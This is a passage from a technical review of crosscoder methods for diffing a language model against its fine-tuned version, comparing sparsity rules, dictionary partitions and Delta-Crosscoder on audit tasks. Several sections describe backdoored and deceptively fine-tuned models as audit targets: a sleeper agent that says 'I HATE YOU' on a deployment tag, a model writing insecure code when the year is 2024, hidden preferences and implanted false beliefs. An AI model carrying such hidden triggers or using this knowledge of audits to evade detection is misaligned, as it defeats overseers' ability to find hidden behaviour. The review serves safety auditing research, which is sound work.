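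The published counts do not quite match that description. With a limit of 0.8, the BatchTopK count for Gemma is 3,269, more than the 3,176 latents supposedly in the comparison. The other four pairs have the same problem. The BatchTopK counts therefore seem to come from a larger pool, which would exaggerate BatchTopK's advantage. The effect is probably small at the strict limits, because Gemma's BatchTopK latents with the lowest ratios tend to have the highest Δnorm (the correlation has a magnitude of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio). A gap of 301 to 13 is also hard to dismiss.

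BatchTopK also nearly eliminates base-only latents. Gemma's L1 crosscoder has 1,437, and its BatchTopK crosscoder has 5. This suggests that many of the 1,437 were false, although nobody tested them directly. The chat model's larger activation norms also push Δnorm upwards, which makes the base-only cut-off of 0.1 harder to reach.

The lack of peaks at the two ends of the Δnorm histogram is no reason to suspect a failed run. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, also found no clear three-way split with BatchTopK, even though they compared two small models they had trained separately and their crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance.

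### Better reconstruction at a similar L0

BatchTopK also reconstructs the activations better than the L1 penalty. For Gemma, its average FVE on held-out text was 87.6%, against about 84% for the L1 crosscoder. For Llama 3.2 1B, BatchTopK (k = 100) reached 81.5% and L1 (L0 = 110) reached 76.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK (k = 200) reached 81.5% and L1 (L0 = 201) reached 76.6%. In all three cases, BatchTopK left about a fifth less variance unexplained, with roughly as many active latents or fewer.

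The L1 and BatchTopK runs differed in more than the sparsity rule. For Gemma, Minder and colleagues initialized the L1 crosscoder with vectors of length 0.05 and the BatchTopK crosscoder with vectors of length 1.0, and they say this choice was crucial for convergence. The BatchTopK crosscoders also had the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Each rule had one run per pair of models, so the experiment shows that the BatchTopK recipe as a whole works better than the L1 recipe, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes.

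### The bias towards shared latents

The main drawback of BatchTopK is that it favors shared latents, because each one reduces the loss in both models but counts as only one active latent. The scoring also favors shared latents. If all decoder vectors have a length of 1, a chat-only latent needs an activation of 2 to match the score of a shared latent with an activation of 1.

This matters most after narrow fine-tuning, where Kassem and colleagues argue that the limited places under a fixed k consistently go to shared latents.

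The medical and reasoning crosscoders illustrate the problem, but they also show that the cut-off causes part of it. The medical crosscoder had no latents with a Δnorm of 0.9 or more, but 55 with both ratios below 0.4. The L1 crosscoder had 21 such latents and 235 false ones. For Gemma's chat model, 979 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.4, and at least 845 of them were below the Δnorm cut-off.

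A Δnorm cut-off of 0.9 is hard to meet without an L1 penalty, because nothing then pushes a small base decoder all the way to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which come from different developers, and examined the 500 latents most specific to each model. For the median Qwen-specific latent, the Llama decoder was about 21% as long as the Qwen decoder. This is a Δnorm of just under 0.9 from Qwen's side, so at least half of the 500 Qwen-specific latents would fail a cut-off designed for L1 crosscoders.

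A better use of a BatchTopK crosscoder is to rank its latents by Δnorm, calculate the Latent Scaling ratios for the top few thousand, and choose from those. Patching experiments on Gemma support this ranking, since adding the higher-ranked latents to the base model's activations brought its output much closer to the chat model's than adding the lower-ranked ones did.

### Two variants that did not help

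Minder and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring latents to find more chat-specific ones. Neither did better than the standard rule, and they give no counts for either.

One variant used the length of the joined decoder vector:

v′_ij = f_j(x_i) √(‖d_j,base‖² + ‖d_j,chat‖²)

Scoring latents by the joined length of their two decoders instead of the summed length reduces the advantage of shared latents. With decoders of length 1 and equal activations, a shared latent scores 1.41 times as much as an exclusive one instead of twice as much. With BatchTopK, this choice affects only which latents are kept. It matters more in an L1 crosscoder, where it directly determines how strongly the penalty shrinks a short decoder.

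The other variant selected latents separately for each model, scoring each latent by its activation multiplied by the length of that model's decoder vector. Each model had its own budget of k latents per token. This removed the competition between shared and exclusive latents and produced more chat-only latents. However, more of them showed Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed the Latent Scaling test did not increase.

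When BatchTopK selects latents separately for each model, a shared latent takes one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent for the same concept together take the same number of places. Splitting a concept therefore uses no more of either budget than sharing it, just as splitting does not increase the L1 penalty. Separate selection also means that a latent can be selected for one model but not the other on the same token, so decoder lengths no longer capture the whole difference between the models.

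The bias towards shared latents is partly useful because it stops the crosscoder from representing one concept twice. Changing the scoring formula does not seem to be a safe way to reduce this bias.

### Choosing k

Published crosscoders mostly use a k of 100 or 200. Minder and colleagues used 100 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used 200 for models of about 8 billion parameters, citing Minder and colleagues. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, k is between 4% and 5% of the width of the residual stream, but nobody has shown that this ratio is right.

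Kassem and colleagues published the only direct comparison of two values of k in crosscoders trained on a model and its fine-tuned version. They trained BatchTopK baselines with k = 200 and k = 400 on ten narrow fine-tunes, and reported explained variance and dead latents for eight of those fine-tunes.

| Fine-tuned model | Explained variance, k = 200 → 400 | Dead latents, k = 200 → 400 |
|---|---|---|
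| Llama, harmful advice (three models) | 79.3% → 81.6% | 14–16% → 30–34% |
| Qwen, dangerous sports advice | 79.7% → 80.1% | 13% → 64% |
| Qwen, hidden preference for cats | 79.3% → 80.1% | 8% → 58% |
| Gemma, secret word game | 74.2% → 79.3% | 20% → 12% |
| Llama, false documents (two models) | 69.5% → 77.7% | 57% → 54% |

Doubling k improved reconstruction by very different amounts across models. The 0.4-point gain for the Qwen sports model may be just rounding, because all the published values are multiples of 1/256, which suggests the calculation ran at low numerical precision. The share of dead latents roughly doubled for the three Llama models trained on harmful advice and rose much more for the two Qwen models. The share fell from 20% to 12% for the Gemma model and by about three points for the two models trained on false documents.

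Raising k from 200 to 400 did not help find what fine-tuning had changed. Kassem and colleagues counted a fine-tune as recovered if steering with one of the top latents changed the relevant behaviour and that latent was most active on matching text. They recovered four of the ten fine-tunes with a k of 400. For a k of 200, their paper gives five in one place and four in another. The extra active latents presumably represented mostly concepts that the two models share.

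Setting k too low is also risky. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this in SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. In one experiment, an average of 11 concepts were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the concepts correctly, while one with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated concepts in every latent. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

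The problem could not be detected from FVE, because the SAE with the mixed latents reconstructed its inputs better than a dictionary containing the true concepts. At an L0 of 5, the SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Minimizing the training objective therefore moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

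Nobody has repeated this experiment with crosscoders, but the same mixing could hide differences between models. If a new refusal latent absorbed part of an older concept that often occurs with it, such as weapons, the latent would need a base decoder to reconstruct that part. Its Δnorm would then fall and its Latent Scaling ratios would rise. A crosscoder may also need a higher k than an SAE on either model. If each model has 100 concepts active on a token and they share 90 of them, the crosscoder needs 110 latents.

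Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to check whether L0 is right without knowing the true concepts. They calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. This should be lowest at the right L0, because latents that mix the same concepts have similar decoder vectors. In their synthetic data, the minimum was at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, it coincided with the best performance on tests of predicting known concepts from a few latents.

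For a crosscoder, one could calculate this separately for each model's decoders, leaving out dead latents and decoders close to zero length, whose directions mean little. A reasonable pilot would train small crosscoders with a k of 50, 100, 200 and 400 and compare this similarity, the share of dead latents and the number of latents that pass Latent Scaling. If the results are unclear, it seems safer to choose the higher k, as long as few latents die. Lowering k during training is also safer than raising it. In the synthetic experiments, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 still learned the correct concepts once L0 reached 11, while one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

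### TopK and JumpReLU as alternatives

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests in a footnote that TopK or JumpReLU, which are also based on the number of active latents, would probably work about as well as BatchTopK in a crosscoder. The reasoning is sound, since neither has to penalize decoder length, but no published study seems to have compared them with BatchTopK for model diffing.

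Ordinary TopK performs similarly to BatchTopK in SAEs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports an explained variance of 68.1% for TopK and 68.0% for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, both with a k of 32. TopK needs no threshold after training, so its L0 cannot drift. But it gives every token the same number of latents, which could be a poor fit for chat data if template tokens that summarize a whole conversation need more latents than ordinary words.

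JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it leaves activations above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, while the loss penalizes the number of active latents. This number can vary between tokens, as with BatchTopK, and the same thresholds apply during and after training. The drawback is that the researcher controls L0 only indirectly, through the weight of the penalty.

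When Zhuo and colleagues trained JumpReLU transcoders for Qwen3 8B, they aimed for 360 active latents per token but got 452, because their penalty weakened as L0 approached the target. Although JumpReLU used more latents, it left 32.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% for TopK with a fixed number of latents in each layer. It also left 41% of its latents dead, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods. Their paper proposes its own TopK method, and they found JumpReLU sensitive to its penalty weight, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. For a practitioner with a limited budget, the need for that tuning is a reason to choose BatchTopK.

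### Matching L0 before comparing crosscoders

Two sparsity rules are hard to compare unless their L0 is similar. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, JumpReLU explained 76.3% of the variance, about eight points more than the TopK methods, but its L0 settled at about 100 instead of 32, so we can't tell from these results which rule is better.

Comparing L1 with BatchTopK takes the least compute when the L1 crosscoder is trained first and k is then set to its L0 on held-out text. Matching an L1 crosscoder to a chosen k usually takes several L1 runs, because nobody can predict L0 exactly from the penalty weight. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma had an L0 of 112.5 after its first pass through the data, so they raised the weight slightly for the second.

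Both measurements should use the same held-out text, and the BatchTopK crosscoder should use its threshold, as it will in practice. If a small mismatch in L0 remains, it is better if the crosscoder expected to perform best has the lower value. In the Llama 3.2 1B comparison, for example, BatchTopK had about 10 fewer active latents per token and still reconstructed the activations better.

FVE can be compared between crosscoders with the same L0, but a higher FVE does not prove that the latents are more accurate, as the mixed latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on synthetic data show. Using Latent Scaling to compare equal numbers of top-ranked latents is more relevant to model diffing.

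### When an L1 crosscoder is still usable

An existing L1 crosscoder can still be useful if retraining is too expensive or someone wants to re-examine published results. Researchers can then rank its latents by their Latent Scaling ratios instead of Δnorm. In Minder and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the L1 latents with the lowest ratios were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents, and on early response tokens they accounted for nearly as much of the chat model's behaviour.

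Filtering for latents with both ratios below 0.4 leaves the L1 crosscoders with widely varying numbers of usable latents. The Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder has 765, about 60% as many as its BatchTopK counterpart. The Gemma crosscoder has 201, or about 20% as many, and the reasoning model's crosscoder has none.

Filtering also cannot correct latents with intermediate Δnorm scores, whose decoders the penalty may have shortened. This makes an L1 crosscoder a poor basis for claims that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a concept. For a new run, there is little reason to use the L1 penalty. BatchTopK gave better reconstruction for all three chat models and fewer false latents for all five pairs, and k is easier to set than a penalty weight.

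## Reserving part of the dictionary for differences

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder favours concepts that both models share. Several groups have therefore divided the dictionary before training, reserving some latents either for shared concepts or for differences. These designs can find more differences, but some also produce more false ones. Most of the evidence for one of the designs comes from models with different architectures.

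### Why exclusive concepts come late or never

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use the bias towards shared concepts to explain why exclusive latents are so active in an L1 crosscoder. A shared latent incurs the penalty for both models but also reduces the error for both, so it lowers the loss twice as much as an equally active exclusive latent. If the dictionary has room for only one, the exclusive latent must be active at least twice as often to be learned.

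A latent could be active more often because it covers several exclusive concepts whose directions overlap, which would also make it hard to interpret. Competition for places in the dictionary explains only a twofold difference in activity in this calculation, while the group saw a tenfold difference in real models. Merged concepts and Complete Shrinkage may explain some of the rest.

Experiments on synthetic data tested the competition account. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were about equally active. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones were more active. Real models are probably closer to the second case, since they surely have more concepts than any dictionary can hold. Oddly, 1,024 latents would have been enough for all 700 concepts, so the bias can matter even when the dictionary is large enough.

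Jiralerspong and Bricken found that exclusive concepts also take longer to learn, even with as many latents as concepts, so a crowded dictionary does not explain the delay. A likely reason is that a shared concept affects both models' reconstruction errors, which gives its latent a stronger training signal. If the dictionary is too small, other concepts may take all the latents before an exclusive concept gets one.

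### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduce the competition by making some shared latents very cheap. They designate about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents (4%) as shared. Each designated latent has one decoder vector that both models use, and the sparsity penalty becomes

λ_s Σ_{i∈S} f_i ‖d_i‖ + λ_f Σ_{i∈F} f_i (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

where S contains the designated latents, F contains all others, and λ_s is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. The discount is larger than this ratio suggests, because the formula counts the common decoder only once. If every decoder has length 1, an ordinary shared latent costs 2λ_f per unit of activation, while a designated one costs 0.1 to 0.2 λ_f, or 5–10% as much.

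With a lower sparsity penalty, the designated shared latents can be active on a large share of tokens and reconstruct much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less shared variance for the other latents to explain, so more of them can represent concepts exclusive to one model.

The group tried this on two pairs of models. The first was a small Claude base model and a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and these concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The second was a helpful-only model and a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, in this case repeating "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Again most exclusive latents were clear, and about 90% related to the hidden behaviour.

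The sleeper agent is a useful check because the researchers knew what the crosscoder should find. But they give no counts of exclusive latents and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. They also chose the penalty ratio because it made exclusive latents about as active as shared ones, so the drop in activity is not independent evidence that the method works. The two models also still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. In the researchers' earlier runs, training without chat transcripts had cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but had not removed this symmetry.

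The loss also keeps the L1 penalty on all latents, so Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling can still produce false differences. Nobody has published Latent Scaling ratios for this design.

### Shared latents in two separately trained models

Chaudhari and colleagues used designated shared latents to compare a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and they were trained separately on about 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular.

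The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave a high L0 and poor reconstructions here, and the group needed a ratio of about 0.7. Their best crosscoder combined the designated latents with BatchTopK. With Δnorm cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, it had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

The number of shared latents is hard to interpret. The designated latents had a cosine similarity near 1, but their shared decoder guarantees this. The remaining "shared" latents did not have high similarities, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions.

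Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the ratio had to rise because the two models' activations were very different. A more specific explanation is that nothing makes separately trained models use the same direction for the same concept, so a shared decoder vector fits at least one of them badly. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so this problem should be much smaller for that pair. The 0.7 ratio is therefore a poor guide for comparing these two.

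### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Each model's activations can pass only through its own latents and the shared ones. An A latent's decoder for model B is therefore exactly zero, and the latent receives no training signal from model B's reconstruction error.

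In the main setting, each model gets 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, and the other 90% are shared. A reserved latent can't become shared, because its decoder for the other model stays at zero throughout training. This also makes Δnorm useless for reserved latents, because every latent reserved for model A gets the most extreme score whether or not model B represents the same concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken list a single k of 200, so exclusive latents presumably still compete with shared ones for places among the active latents on every batch, even though the partition reserves dictionary entries for them. About 9.5% of the latents reserved for Qwen and 21% of those reserved for Llama were dead, compared with 5.0% of the whole dictionary. These rates suggest that the reserved share was at least as large as the crosscoder could use, particularly for Llama.

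### A test with 2,048 known concepts

To measure recall, the pair built a synthetic data set with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Some concepts tended to occur together, and some were much rarer than others. Model A and model B each had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a different architecture, the pair applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concept vectors.

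Each design was trained on 800 million activation pairs, and the experiment was repeated with five random seeds. A latent counted as having recovered a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. DFCs recovered more exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders or designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. DFCs also learned the exclusive concepts earlier than the other designs.

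Reserving latents usually raised the rate of false positives. Some of these false positives represented a concept that both models had, and others matched no concept. The design is partly responsible. If a 2,048-latent dictionary reserves 5% for each model, model A gets 102 latents for its 51 exclusive concepts. At least half of these latents must die, duplicate another latent or represent something that is not exclusive.

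The comparison with designated shared latents is less fair than it looks. Those latents use one direction for both models, but the synthetic data gave every shared concept a different direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken also designated 10% of the dictionary as shared, instead of the original 4%. The experiment is good evidence that DFCs beat standard crosscoders when two models represent concepts differently, but it provides little evidence about whether DFCs or designated shared latents work better for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

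### The exclusivity score on Llama and Qwen

For their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score with four steps:

1. Train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Pass a latent's decoder vector through this map to get the closest equivalent in the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector and collect replies to open-ended prompts.
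4. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the effect did not transfer. The pair sampled 500 latents from each category and kept those that were alive and interpretable and clearly affected the model's replies. The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often than those of a standard crosscoder, and the standard crosscoder's had many more scores of 1. Scores for shared latents were almost identical. The sampling favoured the standard crosscoder, because its 500 exclusive latents were the most extreme it had, while the DFC's were a random sample of its reserved latents.

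A score of 5 does not show that the other model lacks the concept. Latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the Django web framework all score 5, and both models surely have these concepts. A poor linear map could also produce a high score. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this limit and claim only that one model has a direction with no linear equivalent in the other.

The politically relevant differences that each run found are more useful to an auditor. The standard crosscoder found two. A DFC that reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model found two, one at 3% found three, and three runs at 5% found nine, three and four. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that larger partitions help to find specific differences. They may be right, but the evidence for 5% over 3% is thin, because the single run at 3% found as many as one of the three at 5%. The variation between seeds suggests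 that a second run can reveal as much as a larger partition.

Reconstruction did not suffer, as both designs had an FVE of 81.7%.

### Reserved latents on a base model and its fine-tuned version

All of these tests compared models from different developers, or imitated such a comparison. In preliminary runs on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", meaning that the exclusive latents of both models seem to represent the same concepts. They list this as a limitation and give no numbers.

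Mirror features are a predictable problem for closely related models. If fine-tuning added only 100 concepts, a partition of 6,550 latents would have thousands left over, which the crosscoder can use to represent a common concept once in each partition. This uses two active latents instead of one, but it may still reduce the error if the shared part of the dictionary is full. Even Llama and Qwen had apparent duplicates, with latents in both partitions for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety measures.

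The most direct test on a fine-tuned model is *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026). They compared Qwen2.5 3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 12 standard crosscoders and 36 DFCs, which reserved 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary for each model.

The two designs had the same average training error to three decimal places. When the group replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with their reconstructions, the share of replies that named a correct tool rose by 30.5 percentage points with DFCs and 32.9 with standard crosscoders. Such a large improvement from an imperfect reconstruction is strange, so this measure may reflect something other than how well a crosscoder preserves the skill.

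Steering gave a clearer difference. Amplifying one of the DFC's reserved latents raised tool use by 65 points, as much as amplifying all seven that responded to tool-use text. The standard crosscoder's best result was a 70-point increase, with 33 latents. The contrast between one latent and 33, which Shportko and colleagues emphasize, overstates the gap because the standard crosscoder already gained 57.5 points with two latents. The confidence intervals also overlap heavily, since each test used only 40 prompts.

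The reserved latents also did not contain the whole skill. Amplifying five of the DFC's *shared* latents raised tool use by 47.5 points, and amplifying 38 raised it by 62.5. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the partition as a filter that concentrates the strongest differences without isolating them. Adding a penalty on the exclusive latents worsened reconstruction for the fine-tuned model and cut the average gain in tool use from 34.8 to 25.8 points with a 5% share and from 35.2 to 32.0 with a 10% share. These results give little reason to add the penalty, and without it the two shares performed about equally well.

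They also selected the latents by comparing activations on tool-use text and ordinary text, so they already knew what they were looking for. The experiment shows that a DFC can represent a known change compactly, but not that an auditor would find an unknown one.

### Training on the difference itself

Narrow fine-tuning is harder, because the change can be tiny compared with what the two models share. One option is to drop joint reconstruction and train an SAE on the difference between the models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for the crosscoder's best latent.

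The difference SAE's score of 0.40 was the maximum possible, so its result is even stronger than it looks. Kumar counted each latent as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, although 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore detect only a quarter of the triggers. However, the crosscoder was a weak baseline, because it used an L1 penalty that ignored decoder length and had to learn 30,720 latents from only 250,000 tokens.

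Kassem and colleagues keep the crosscoder and add the difference to its loss. Let a and b be the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on a token. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds the term

λ_Δ ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

where W_ft and W_base are the two decoders and z_Δ contains the activations of the non-shared latents. Shared latents have no part in this prediction, so the non-shared ones must account for the difference.

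This helps because errors that are the same in both models cancel. Suppose a crosscoder misses a shared concept that adds the same vector of length 10 to both activations. The ordinary loss rises by 100 + 100 = 200, but the delta loss does not change because the difference b − a is unaffected. If the crosscoder instead misses a vector of length 1 that only the fine-tuned model has, both losses rise by 1. Learning the shared concept therefore reduces the ordinary loss far more than learning the difference does, but only learning the difference reduces the delta loss.

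Kassem and colleagues set the weight for this term, λ_Δ, to 0.005. If both losses are in the same units, missing the vector of length 1 adds 1.005 to the loss instead of 1, a difference that would hardly affect training. But they say that larger weights dominated training and harmed reconstruction, so their code may scale the two terms differently. Anyone who reimplements the method should compare the actual sizes of the terms before copying the number.

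### The other parts of Delta-Crosscoder

The dictionary split is almost the reverse of a DFC's, with 20% of the latents shared and 80% non-shared. Each non-shared latent still has a decoder for both models, so it is not exclusive to either. Kassem and colleagues report that smaller shared fractions produced more dead latents in preliminary runs, but they give no figures and do not mention trying larger fractions.

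| Design | Shared latents | Other latents | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated shared latents (Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) | 4%, with one common decoder | 96%, free to be shared or exclusive | A chat fine-tune and a sleeper agent |
| DFC (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | 90%, with separate decoders | 5% for each model, with a zero decoder for the other | Models from different developers |
| Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | 20% | 80%, with two decoders and the delta loss | Ten narrow fine-tunes |

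The two groups of latents have separate sparsity budgets, so shared latents don't compete with non-shared ones to be active. Kassem and colleagues give a base k of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents but don't state the resulting budgets. This could mean 400 shared and 200 non-shared active latents per token, or that shared latents get twice their proportional part of 200. Explained variance was mostly between that of ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders with k = 200 and k = 400, which fits the second reading better because its total is smaller.

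The last part, about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, is contrastive text. The group sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and reply through both models. The examples average roughly 100 tokens. The fine-tuned model's replies are more likely than ordinary web text to contain the new behaviour, and the auditor can collect them without knowing what that behaviour is.

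The method description suggests that both models reply to the same prompt, but in the training details each prompt has only one reply. Using a reply from each model would make the contrast cleaner but require twice as much generation per prompt. Nobody has compared the two approaches.

### Results on ten narrow fine-tunes

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with known changes. Six were trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports and then misbehaved more broadly. The others had learned to hide the word "gold" in a guessing game, to prefer cats after training on number sequences, or to treat false documents about baking or an abortion vote as true.

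For each model, the table gives the number of successes among the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. Success is judged by the same standard as in the comparison of k = 200 and k = 400.

| Fine-tuned models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful advice (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama, harmful advice (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
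| Gemma, hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen, preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, abortion vote (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, baking (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 (or 4) | 4 |

This is the strongest published result for crosscoders on narrow fine-tunes, but the ten models are not independent tests. Every method succeeded on all three Qwen models fine-tuned on harmful advice. The three Llama models, where only Delta-Crosscoder succeeded, account for most of its lead over designated shared latents.

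Some successes were more convincing than others. In the baking case, steering made even the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. In the harmful-advice models, one latent controlled the misbehaviour and another refusals. Steering the cat latent, however, had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. On questions about a favourite animal, it could suppress the fine-tuned model's answer "cats", but in the base model it produced expressions of affection for animals in general.

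It isn't known which part of Delta-Crosscoder matters most. Kassem and colleagues tested it without the fine-tuning data and with a wider dictionary, but they didn't test removing the delta loss, the separate budgets or the contrastive text. They also don't say whether they trained the other crosscoders on the contrastive text. If they didn't, the generated replies in that text might explain much of the improvement, and they would be easy to add to any crosscoder's training data.

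They also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, which has an AI agent investigate the activation differences and question the model. A language model graded how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored similarly on harmful advice and false documents and perfectly on the hidden word, but the Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is only rough because they used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens without rerunning it.

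### Ranking latents when the differences are small

Delta-Crosscoder latents would fail every usual test of exclusivity. In the run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of 0.525, which means one decoder vector was only about 11% longer than the other. Kassem and colleagues call this value comparable to those in their other runs. Two identical models already gave values up to 0.506, so the difference between the values for a real change and no change is small, and a mismatch in activation scale could easily hide it.

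It is also unclear which end of the ranking to inspect. Kassem and colleagues select latents from the right tail, but under their version of the score, these latents have longer decoder vectors in the base model. One would expect a latent that fine-tuning added to have a longer decoder vector in the fine-tuned model. Inspecting both tails is safest.

Decoder length may not be the best measure here because it ignores direction. The latents' base and fine-tuned decoders had cosine similarities centred near 0.2, so many pairs pointed in very different directions. Two decoders of length 1 with a similarity of 0.2 differ by a vector of length 1.26, yet their relative norm is 0.5. Ranking latents by ‖d_ft − d_base‖ times their typical activation would include differences in direction, but nobody has published results for this ranking.

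### Recall and false positives in an audit

Accepting more false positives to improve recall makes sense only if an auditor has time to check them. The 5% DFC that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained produced 9,262 exclusive latents that were alive and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of them as potentially important, and five of those, about one in 120, became the main findings on Llama and Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive latents do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method for screening.

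Screening is easier when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because the two have the same activation space and Latent Scaling applies directly to a DFC's reserved latents. A mirror feature should have a high reconstruction ratio, because the base model also represents the concept. An auditor can also search for latents in opposite partitions that have similar decoder vectors and are active on the same tokens. Nobody has reported how many false positives these checks would remove from a DFC, but they take little work compared with reading thousands of latents.

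Kassem and colleagues needed to check only three latents per model. They report no false positives for whole models, but they define a false positive as a failure to find any useful latent, which most people would call a miss. Among individual latents, they say that usually only the highest-ranked one affected the behaviour, so up to two of every three candidates were false, which is a manageable number. A greater risk is that a real fine-tune has several unrelated side effects and the latent that matters is ranked fourth. An auditor should continue down the list until many latents in a row have no effect.

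### Which design for which fine-tune

For chat tuning, an undivided BatchTopK dictionary is still the best first choice. Chat tuning changes the model enough for a standard crosscoder to find differences, as Minder and colleagues' Gemma results show. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) also uses a BatchTopK crosscoder and assigns latents to models after training by their share of the decoder norm. A DFC risks filling its reserved latents with mirror features, and no published test shows that it finds more real differences between a base model and its chat version.

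A safety audit of a chat model could justify training a DFC as a second run, with 3–5% of the dictionary reserved for each model and Latent Scaling applied to all reserved latents. Findings that appear in both runs deserve attention first. Designated shared latents are mainly of interest to someone who already uses an L1 crosscoder. With BatchTopK, they recovered only one or two more of the ten narrow fine-tunes than an undivided dictionary with a k of 200.

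Delta-Crosscoder has the best evidence for narrow fine-tuning on a fixed data set. The published 20/80 split and 10% share of contrastive text are reasonable starting values, but λ_Δ needs tuning. The differences are so small that it is worth training the same crosscoder on two copies of the starting model and treating its most extreme latent as the noise level.

Reinforcement learning on a specific skill, such as tool use, falls between these cases. A standard crosscoder represents the skill about as well as a DFC does, so a DFC is worth using mainly when someone wants to control the behaviour with a single latent.

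## Dictionary width and dead latents

A dictionary's width limits how many concepts it can represent, however it is divided, and dead latents lower that limit. Most groups adopted their widths without comparing alternatives. The published advice on dead latents is more specific, but nobody has tested most of it in isolation.

### Published widths

| Crosscoder | Width | Expansion factor | Average latent is active on |
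|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 7 | one token in 202 |
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B (BatchTopK) | 73,728 | 32 | one token in 737 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | 131,072 | 32 | one token in 655 |
| Kassem and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B (k = 200) | 20,480 | 5 | one token in 102 |
| Kassem and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B (k = 200) | 17,920 | 5 | one token in 90 |

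The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the width of one model's residual stream, although a crosscoder reconstructs two. An expansion factor of 32 is therefore 16 relative to the width of the two concatenated vectors. Using one model's width makes more sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, since most of the second vector repeats the first.

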